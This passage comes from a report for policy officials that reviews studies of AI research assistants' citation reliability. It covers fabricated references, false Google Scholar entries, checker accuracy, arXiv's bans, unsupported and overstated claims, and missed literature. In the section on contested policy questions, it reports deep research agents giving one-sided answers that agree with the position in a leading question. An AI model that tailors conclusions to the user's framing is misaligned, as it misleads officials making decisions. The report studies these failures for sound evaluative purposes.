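This figure leaves out papers that journals rejected. Alison Johnston, a co-editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Grounded AI says that the software it sells to publishers flags around ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. That claim is compatible with the 85.3%, since journals could reject many bad manuscripts and still rarely correct the reference lists of those they accept.

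Once a fabricated reference is in print, it usually stays there. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works. In one of these articles, 18 of the 30 references were fake.

### False entries in Google Scholar

Google Scholar lists some works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. This helps with old books and obscure reports, but it also means that a fabricated reference can get its own entry once a paper containing it is online. Zhao and colleagues found that entries for publications that don't exist have multiplied since 2024.

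These entries weaken the existence check where it relies most on Google Scholar. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers consistently citing the same title. This rule accepts real works that no index covers, but it would also accept an invented title that several authors had copied from one another or got from the same model. For an official, a Google Scholar entry marked as a citation, with no link to the work, is a reason to keep looking. Only the work itself, or a record from its publisher or a library, should count as proof that the work exists.

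False entries can also mislead careful authors. Sakai and colleagues point out that a bad reference may come from Google Scholar or a reference manager, so it does not prove that the author used a language model. Tay reports that 41.5% of the 97 researchers in *GhostCite*'s survey said they pasted in ready-made reference data without checking it. He also warns that academic search tools depend on Semantic Scholar and similar indexes. If these indexes take in fake records, the code that stops a tool from inventing references will not filter them out.

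### How accurate automated checkers are

Several free programs now automate part of the check. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, ranging from untraceable works to wrong DOIs.

| Checker | Problem references found (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
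|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The two programs that missed the fewest problem references also flagged about half of the sound ones. If RefChecker accepts a reference, it is probably fine, but a flag is only a reason to check it by hand. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document, so the programs could easily rank differently on other documents.

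*CiteAudit* tested its own checker, the commercial checker GPTZero and several general models on a larger set of 3,356 references from real papers, 467 of which were wrong or non-existent. Its checker extracts each reference, searches the web and scholarly sites, and compares every detail with the records it finds.

| Checker | Bad references found (of 467) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 2,889) |
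|---|---|---|
| *CiteAudit*'s own system | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 11% |

The same researchers designed the winning system and the test, so the system's lead may shrink on other people's data. The test also covered only academic references, while policy papers cite a mix of sources, and none of the general models tested is current as of December 2026.

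Even a checker that wrongly flags only 5% of sound references can flag more sound references than fabricated ones when few are fabricated. If a policy paper has 100 references and two are fabricated, a checker as good as *CiteAudit*'s would probably find both and wrongly flag about five others. Looking up seven references by hand is manageable. A checker that flags half of all sound references would leave about 50 to look up, which saves much less time.

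Models can perform very differently on artificial errors than on real documents. The *CiteAudit* researchers also made a test set by altering the details of real references. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 sound references in that set, but it wrongly flagged almost half of the sound references from real papers. The researchers noticed that the general models did not reliably search the web even when told to, and that it was hard to see what evidence they had used. Asking an assistant whether a list of references is real therefore works as an existence check only if the assistant links to the record it found for each one and someone opens the links.

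Some developers have not measured false alarms. The program in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) mainly checks for authors who do not match the title, and its developers acknowledge that they still need to test it on a mixture of real and fabricated references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) did look for false alarms, using GPT-4.1 mini with web search to check 75 references that its software had called hallucinated, and found that eight were real.

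Checkers can flag real references as suspicious. The one Tay used marked seven of his 100 references as especially suspicious, but all seven were real. Some had no DOI, some had appeared under more than one title, and one had lost the first word of its title, so "Cite Unseen" became "Unseen".

### arXiv's penalties

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output, 404 Media reported. His examples included hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make further changes. After the ban, arXiv would accept these authors' papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted them.

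arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a slightly milder version to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases, typically for three submissions. It normally holds all the authors of a paper responsible. The exceptions are people whose names someone added without their knowledge, and large collaborations, which arXiv expects to identify and discipline the member at fault.

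Dietterich argued that if authors have not checked the model's output, readers cannot trust anything in the paper. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties because the author may have copied the reference from a faulty database. In that case, the error did not come from the author's use of a language model, but the author still cited a work without opening it. For an official deciding how much of a policy paper to check, either explanation is a good reason to look at the other references.

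arXiv may struggle to apply the rule widely. Its software looks for suspect papers and readers can report others, but staff have to judge each case and hear appeals. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that Zhao's estimates imply thousands of offending manuscripts a year. If arXiv punishes only a few of them, he argued, authors will have little reason to change.

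On 1 October, arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month, mainly because of the volume of AI-generated papers, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026). It still received 42,000 new papers that month, up from just over 30,000 in March, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

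## How often the cited source supports the claim

In studies of AI research assistants, the share of claims that the cited source did not support ranged from about one in nine to more than half. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions, in how the researchers matched claims to sources, and in who judged the match. The long, cited reports that most resemble policy papers have some of the highest failure rates.

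### Pages that open but do not support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on questions from a set of 130. Software then split each report into sentences and matched each sentence to the pages it cited. Every claim-citation pair went through three tests:

- **Working link:** software tried to open the page.
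- **Relevance:** a model judge, meaning a language model that assesses other models' output, decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence.
- **Factual support:** the judge decided whether the page backed the specific facts, numbers and dates in the sentence.

The passenger survey in the earlier bus pass example would probably pass the first two tests but fail the third, because it contains nothing about employment.

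These were the results for the 11 commercial models:

| Model | Link worked | Page was relevant | Page supported the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
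| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All of these models scored above 94% on working links and above 80% on relevance, but only 39–77% on factual support. GPT-5.4's citations nearly always led to a working page on the right topic, but fewer than half of the pages supported the stated facts. Newer models sometimes scored lower than older ones, with Claude Opus 4.6 well below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

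The three open models often failed to produce a cited report. OSS-120B produced one for 40% of questions, Llama 4 Maverick for 30% and Pixtral Large for 17%. Every success rate of this kind in the study is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each model was tested on 30 questions rather than all 130. Differences of a few percentage points between models therefore mean little.

### How strict the test was

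Several features of the method make support look rarer than it is. One is that the software applies a citation at the end of a passage to every preceding sentence that has no citation of its own. For example, a paragraph might have two sentences of background and a third that cites a labour market survey for a figure. If the survey contains the figure but not the background, the software counts one success and two failures, although a reader might take the citation to cover only the figure. This rule penalises a model that cites once per paragraph more than one that cites a source in every sentence, so it may also explain some of the differences between models.

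A claim also fails if its facts are missing from the text that the software retrieved, even if a person might find them in a chart or a downloadable table. Because the judge checks one page at a time, a sentence that combines findings from two reports can fail against both. The relevance scores may also be too low, since the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words.

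By contrast, one rule let the judge pass a claim whose facts were merely consistent with the page, which is a weaker standard than support.

The judge's mistakes could raise or lower the scores. The researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50–100 of its decisions by hand, a small sample for a test that included more than 2,000 link checks for GPT-5.4 alone. On balance, the true rates of support are probably somewhat higher than 39–77%. But tests with different rules have also found large shortfalls in long reports, so this test's strictness is unlikely to explain the whole problem.

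### What happens when an agent searches more

Onweller and colleagues also tested whether more research leads to better citations. They limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls (individual actions such as running a search).

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
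| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Opus 4.6. Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so a reader who checked only those would not have noticed the decline.

Some of these percentages seem to come from very few citations. GPT-5.4's 78.6% would match 11 successes out of 14. If the sample was that small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 52% to 92%. Even so, the fall to 17% is too large to put down to chance, and the 17% appears to rest on at least 120 pairs. The decline for Opus 4.6 is less certain because its 80.0% could come from a sample as small as five, although the scores do fall almost steadily as the limit rises.

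Onweller and colleagues suggest that information overload leads the models to mix up facts from different pages as the number of pages grows. The experiment can't separate this from other effects of a higher search limit. With more searches, a model may write a longer report, make more specific claims, or let one citation cover more sentences. In that last case, the matching rule would count more failures even if the model hadn't mixed up any facts.

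*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured how far the conclusions in AI-written reports went beyond the documents cited. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, but within any one system the number of documents made almost no difference, which is some evidence against a general effect of citing more documents. These results give an author no reason to check fewer citations after a deeper search.

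### Contested policy questions

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) tested public search tools and deep research agents in August 2025. Of its 303 questions, 168 came from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public debates. Experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine supplied the rest.

For each statement in an answer, the researchers recorded which sources it cited and used GPT-5 to judge which of the listed sources supported it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supported the statement. The researchers also counted relevant statements, with or without a citation, that none of the listed sources supported.

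| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements with no support | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79% | 13% | 55% |
| You.com deep research | 72% | 75% | 63% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62% | 90% | 95% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58% | 98% | 63% |
| Gemini deep research | 50% | 54% | 80% |
| You.com ARI | 39% | 63% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31% | 59% | 70% |

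The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40% instead of 50%. GPT-5's judgements correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62 on 100 checks), so small gaps between systems are not meaningful.

GPT-5's deep research agent wrote the longest answers, at 142 statements on average, and still had the highest citation accuracy, so a long report can be well supported. You.com's ARI listed about 199 sources per answer but had one of the lowest accuracy rates.

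Citation accuracy can also make a report look better supported than it is, because it leaves out statements without citations. Perplexity's and Copilot's agents gave only two or three citations for every ten statements. Around 60% of those citations were accurate, but at least 90% of the relevant statements were not supported by any listed source.

An answer counted as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against the position in the question. Most of the deep research agents gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions. When GPT-5's agent was asked about the same debate from opposite directions, it agreed with the position in the question each time.

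The wording of the questions encouraged this to some extent. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", which calls for reasons on only one side. But officials often ask leading questions too, especially when a minister has already chosen a policy. An easy precaution is to ask whether a policy works instead of why it works.

### Google's AI Overviews

Two studies of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, reached very different conclusions. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, divided the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims, and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. The pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

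The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower, because the researchers did not read cited social media posts or videos. If those had supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would have been about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts and school closure notices had also changed by the time the software saved the page. Half of all the searches were about sport, and only 162 overviews were about politics. About 6% of the claims in the politics overviews were unsupported, which was better than average.

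In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found much weaker support in September 2026. They sent Google 3,611 health questions written to test chatbots, and a small specialised model classified only 47% of the cited statements as supported. The model was stricter than human coders on a sample of 100 statements, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 57%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, and Google's overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

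By contrast, Xu and colleagues had found support for 95% of health claims, although those claims came from only 74 overviews. The product may have changed between the studies. The health questions were also longer and harder than a typical search, but difficulty probably explains only a small part of the gap, because support in Agnoli's data fell from 52% for the simplest questions to just 46% for the most complex.

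The rule for matching claims to pages probably matters more. Xu and colleagues checked each claim against every page the overview cited, typically eight. Agnoli and colleagues checked a statement only against the pages cited for it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) shows how much this rule can change the result. The study used real conversations with several chatbots and tests of GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok-4.3. Depending on the assistant, the citation directly after a claim supported it only 30–46% of the time. A page cited elsewhere in the answer, or one the assistant had found but not cited, supported many other claims. The researchers found no support in any of these pages for at least 15–20% of claims.

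A claim can be true even if its cited source doesn't support it. Agnoli and colleagues also compared the overviews with marking schemes written by physicians, and found that better-supported overviews were no more accurate. Overviews without citations scored about as well as the others. One possible reason is post-rationalisation, where the model writes the answer first and adds citations afterwards. An author who finds an unsupported claim should therefore look for a better source before deleting it, but can't keep the claim on the basis of the original citation.

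### Legal research tools

Specialist tools that search a trusted collection can also misstate what they find. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked three commercial legal research tools 202 questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as wrong if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support a key point. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI answered about 17% of questions wrongly, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 33% wrongly.

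Ask Practical Law AI's rate looks low partly because it refused to answer, gave an irrelevant answer or cited nothing for 62% of questions. Close to half of its remaining answers were wrong.

Many of the wrong answers cited real cases, so checking that the cases existed would not have caught the errors. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorised camping on state land a crime, and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the court struck that law down. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had found a federal provision unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. Policy sources can cause the same confusion, as when a parliamentary committee's report quotes a witness whose view the committee goes on to reject.

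Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers, so their 17–33% isn't comparable with the 11% of claims that Xu and colleagues found unsupported. In Xu's study, 58% of Google's overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. The legal tools' lower rate doesn't show that they cite better than Google, because Magesh's graders looked for support only for the key points. Length may also explain part of Westlaw's higher rate than Lexis+ AI's, since its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219.

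### Which rate applies to a policy paper

The table converts the main results into failure rates and shows how the tests differed.

| Study | What the researchers tested | What they counted | Who judged | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Research reports by 11 commercial models | Each sentence with each page it cited | A language model | 23–61% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Search tools and deep research agents, August 2025 | Each citation | GPT-5 | 21–69% |
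| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews on health, September 2026 | Each cited statement, against the pages cited for it | A small specialised model, corrected using human checks | 43% |
| Magesh and colleagues | Legal research tools, March–May 2024 | Each whole answer | The researchers | 17–33% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews on trending searches, March–April 2026 | Each claim, against all pages cited in the overview | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 11% |

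The first two rows are closest to policy research because they cover long answers to open questions, with each statement checked against its own citations. They suggest that an author using a deep research agent of that generation should have expected at least a fifth of its citations, and often about half, to fail a strict support check. The 11% rate is a better guide to quick factual searches. Older results for individual statements fall between these rates. Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that about 30% of statements by GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, according to a summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026).

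Human authors also cite sources that don't support their claims, so none of these rates should be compared with zero.

### Where an agent loses the evidence

Many deep research agents divide their work among several models. A searcher extracts or summarises web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source systems of this kind. It compared sentences from each stage with the material that stage received, to separate new errors from inherited ones.

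The systems were most reliable when they handled one document at a time. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 4% of the extracts from single pages were faulty. The rate rose to 62% when the searcher summarised several pages together, and to 71% in the researcher's notes. In MS-Agent, the rate rose from 1% in single-page summaries to 47% in the researcher's notes. These faults included invented statements and accurate statements with missing or incomplete citations.

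Not every note reaches the final report. Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in AI-Q's reports to their origin and attributed 85% to the orchestrator. Their method probably overstates the orchestrator's share, because they worked backwards from the report and stopped at the first stage with an error. If both the researcher and the orchestrator had made mistakes, they attributed the error only to the orchestrator. The automated verdicts also matched human ones on only 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

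About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were invented statements. In the rest, the system had supporting material but cited it incompletely, didn't cite it, or had already lost the record of where it came from. An author can often fix these errors by finding the right source among the pages the agent read. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which readers cannot look up.

In TrajectoryKit's reports, only 7% of the claims that needed a citation had one that supported them, compared with 59% in AI-Q's. TrajectoryKit used a small model, gpt-oss-20b, at every stage, and 95% of the errors in its reports were inventions, typically a precise statistic attached to a real source. These errors are especially dangerous in a policy paper because an exact figure with a real source looks well researched.

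According to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Van Dort and Heuss found that even within a single model, the decision to cite was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of supported claims from about 65% to 70% across 50 questions. The gain is only slightly larger than the statistical uncertainty in each figure (about four points), so it may be due to chance. But an author can easily try both changes by asking an assistant to collect exact passages from each source before it drafts anything, and to leave out whatever it can't cite.

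### Results for newer models

Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or early 2026, and evidence on later ones is thinner. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports a test of deep research agents on a narrow technical subject, how strongly a muscle protein binds calcium. The agents that used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cited no invented papers. But when the researchers compared the experimental details in the reports with data collected by experts, Opus 4.8 was right only 40% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 37%. These scores may count details the agents missed as well as ones they got wrong.

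Newer models seem to do better on broad conclusions. Singha Roy and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini Deep Research on four sets of research questions. On each set, at most 1.8% of any system's conclusions received the worst score, which includes conclusions with no basis in the cited documents. Their test was easier than Onweller's because they checked only the main conclusions and accepted support from any document the report cited.

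Luna had one of the best overall scores, even though it opened only 19% of the pages it cited. For the rest, it presumably relied on short search engine extracts, which can omit a study's limitations. Wholly unsupported conclusions were rare, but for every system, at least 22% of conclusions were materially stronger than their source documents supported.

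## How models overstate findings and leave out relevant work

Readers easily miss it when a paper overstates a source's finding, because a quick look at the source still shows the right subject and often the right figure. AI research assistants also overlook relevant studies.

### Distortions that survive a quick look

Assistants often leave out a source's qualifications. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC of how assistants answer questions about the news, gives an example. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, a US Geological Survey model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. When a Spanish broadcaster later asked Gemini about the death toll, it answered only that the Survey had initially estimated the toll could exceed 10,000. An official deciding how much emergency aid to send could mistake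 that for the expected toll.

A missing qualification can also make a finding look weaker. In the same study, ChatGPT reported that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. The source counted 219 disasters but investigated only the 29 for which there was enough information. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

A model can also apply a finding to people outside the group studied. The draft paper on bus passes applied a result for under-25s in one city to unemployed people in general. Peters and Chin-Yee found in 2025 that models often broaden findings in this way when they summarise scientific papers.

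A model can cite the right source and quote the right figure but still overstate a finding by presenting an association as a cause. Suppose a survey finds that homes with smart meters use 6% less electricity than other homes. A model writes that smart meters cut electricity use by 6%, and a department uses this to estimate the savings from installing them everywhere. But people who asked for a meter may already have been trying to save energy, so the meters themselves may have saved much less.

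Finally, an assistant may cite a related study as if it answered the user's question. Suppose a department asks whether free breakfasts improve attendance at secondary schools. The assistant says researchers have largely settled the question, and cites a trial that measured how breakfasts affected test scores in primary schools. The trial is relevant, but it studied younger children and a different outcome.

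### How often conclusions go too far

Checking one sentence against one passage will miss many of these distortions, because the evidence that limits a claim is often elsewhere in the source. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore used two language model agents. For each main conclusion in a report, one agent searched all the cited documents for supporting evidence, and the other searched them for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A model judge then compared the evidence with the conclusion and scored the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

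One report concluded that one design for image generators looked more promising than another. A paper it cited found that people preferred pictures from the first design, but that design scored lower on a standard test, as a table in the same paper showed. A reader who stopped at the first supporting sentence would have approved the claim.

The table shows the range of results across four sets of research questions.

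| System | Conclusions overstated (score 3–5) | Severely overstated (score 4–5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST (open) | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Even the two GPT-5.6 models overstated about a quarter of their conclusions. The Claude models overstated about half, but few of these overstatements were severe. Gemini's agent wrote the longest reports, but length probably explains little of its result, since longer reports from the same system scored only slightly worse. The second agent was looking for problems, so it judged the reports more strictly than most readers would. The gaps between systems are therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

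In May and June 2025, for a study by the EBU and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

Much of that 45% reflects poor sourcing rather than distortion. Sourcing problems were the most common type, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing links and citations that did not support the claim. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15–24% for the other assistants. The journalists found significant inaccuracies in 20% of all answers, missing context in 14%, and opinion presented as fact in 6%.

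Several of these errors would be serious in a policy paper. Copilot presented as fact the White House's explanation of how it calculated its tariffs, although several economists had disputed it. Perplexity found no coverage of one allegation on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, the allegation was false. In a policy paper, the same mistake would be to report that a scheme has no effect because the model found no evaluation of it.

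These results call for some caution because broadcasters have an interest in how assistants treat their work, and companies have since replaced the models tested. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025.

### When the abstract already overstates

An assistant can also overstate a finding by faithfully summarising an abstract that overstates it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in papers evaluating AI generalise from a particular model to AI as a whole. In its example, a study tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, then reaches regulators as evidence that AI fails at clinical diagnosis. In such cases the human authors have already dropped the qualification, and a model that reads only the abstract cannot restore it.

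Abstracts also tend to sound more certain than the discussion sections of the same papers. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly about 14,000 articles stated their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusions. In six of the eight journals, including those on healthcare and sustainability, the discussion was the most cautious. The social science and humanities journals showed little difference.

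Thelwall measured how a model read these articles, not how it summarised them, and all eight journals came from one publisher. But the finding matters for health and environmental policy whenever a paywall limits an assistant to the abstract. An author should read the discussion section as well as the abstract for any claim that affects a recommendation.

### Related studies presented as answers

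*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested whether models say clearly that nobody has answered a question. It used 40 questions from papers newly accepted at the Conference on Language Modeling, an academic AI conference. Expert reviewers had accepted the papers as new, and the papers first became public after the models' training.

Zyskind asked each model, as a researcher might, whether anyone had already studied the question. The model could search for papers published before the conference's submission deadline, but not for the paper that contained the answer. In a fresh session, Zyskind then gave the model the papers it had found and required a yes or no answer. Comparing the two replies shows whether a model reaches the right judgement but fails to report it. Two language models classified the replies from the first session.

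| Model | Judged the question unstudied when required to choose | Said so plainly in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |

The other ordinary answers rarely claimed outright that someone had studied the question. Most called it partly studied, or called it open but said earlier papers had done most of the research. When asked whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share, GPT-6 Sol answered "Yes—substantially" and cited a paper that had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history. When required to choose, the same model said that nobody had studied the question.

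The models were much clearer when Zyskind gave them a paper that answered the question, and said so plainly in 88–100% of ordinary answers.

Zyskind also examined how the answers described individual papers. GPT-6 Astra graded each cited paper from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (answers the question) without seeing the answer that cited it. A grade of 3 meant that the paper differed from the question in one core part, such as its setting, method or outcome. Across the 40 questions, the models made 43 claims that a paper answered the question or differed from it in only one core part. Of those claims, 34 were wrong because the paper differed in several core parts or was even less related to the question. When Zyskind asked the models to check those papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

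A check that rejected every claim would also have caught those errors, so Zyskind tested whether the models kept correct claims. Zyskind took questions that published papers had answered and changed one part, two parts or the whole field. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 138 wrong claims about the questions with larger changes, and rejected 120 of them (87%) in the separate check. They kept 230 of 245 correct claims (94%) about questions with one change.

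Because a model also did the grading, these figures partly measure whether models agree with one another. But Astra's assessment of its own answers does not explain the result, because the other five models rejected 25 of their 28 wrong claims on the 40 questions from new papers.

Closely related work seems to cause much of the vagueness. When Zyskind replaced only the closest paper with one on the same general topic, the share of vague answers to constructed questions fell from 61% to 33%. The models judged more than 90% of those questions open in both cases. More capable models may not solve the problem by themselves. Among 22 models, the more capable ones tended to judge more accurately but show a larger gap between their judgements and their answers.

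### How to get a plainer answer

Zyskind corrected the answers by using a template to rebuild them from judgements the model had already made. Each rebuilt answer begins with the model's yes-or-no verdict. It then explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered, based on the model's separate check of that paper, and lists the other papers as related work. The model does not rewrite the text, so it cannot make the verdict unclear again.

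The rebuilt version raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. When all six models received the same papers, the average rose from 52% to 92%. Telling the models to state their verdict first raised the average only to 63%, because the descriptions of earlier papers still made the question sound partly answered. The template repeats any mistake in the verdict, so it doesn't correct a model that wrongly treats a question as settled.

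An official can get much of the same benefit by rewording the request. Zyskind took 30 constructed questions that were still open and asked the models which published studies had addressed each one and what they had found. Astra's share of plain answers rose from 3% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's rose from 47% to 90%. Of the wordings tested, asking whether a question was "novel" produced the largest gaps.

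Most of Zyskind's questions were about machine learning, so the percentages may not apply to policy. But officials face the same problem whenever no study matches their proposal exactly and they must decide whether evidence from another country, age group or scheme is close enough. If an assistant calls the question "substantially studied", a department may skip a pilot it needs.

Officials can easily adapt the separate check by asking the assistant whether each cited study's population, policy, setting and outcome match the proposal, then confirming the answer in the study itself. In the school breakfast example, this would show that the age group and outcome both differed from those in the proposal.

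### Relevant work the tools did not find

Researchers can count the studies a search misses only if they already know what it should find. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* tested whether five tools could find 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Schultz and colleagues had collected the articles for a review published in 2025. Al Kalbani, Schultz and three colleagues ran the test in July and August 2026.

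| Tool | Model | Articles found (of 102) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 |
| Claude's web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 |

The five tools together named 57 of the 102 articles. Gemini may have found a few more, because it reported 35 but named only 16. Most of the articles mention the plume only in passing, so a reviewer could do without many of them. But each tool found only 4 to 12 of the 18 articles that discuss the plume substantially.

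Lack of access explains much of the shortfall. When the researchers repeated the search with a university library login, Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. The login gave the tools access to subscription journals and to some websites that had blocked them, so the separate effect of each change is unknown. Without the login, the tools could not always access even free articles. The American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles.

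Poor access can also skew the evidence a tool finds. The five tools found 78% of the articles published since 2020, but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Some older articles exist online only as scanned images, which a text search cannot read. A policy researcher who relied on such a search could miss an early evaluation that found no effect and cite only newer, more favourable ones. Missing evidence may also contribute to the one-sided answers that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found in their test of policy debates.

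The study covered one topic, ran each search once and required an exact phrase, so a search on a policy question could do better or worse. Al Kalbani and colleagues recommend searching with library access, looking separately for older work, and reading the tool's search record to see which sites blocked it. For policy research, it would also make sense to search the websites of the departments and agencies that might have evaluated the policy.

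### What the tools did with every article in hand

In the next test, the researchers gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions from uploaded documents. Each tool had to record, among other things, whether an article discussed the plume substantially or only mentioned it. All three correctly identified the 18 articles that discussed it substantially. But Claude Code also put 40% of the other 84 articles in that category, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%. As a result, only 21–35% of the articles that each tool put in the category belonged there.

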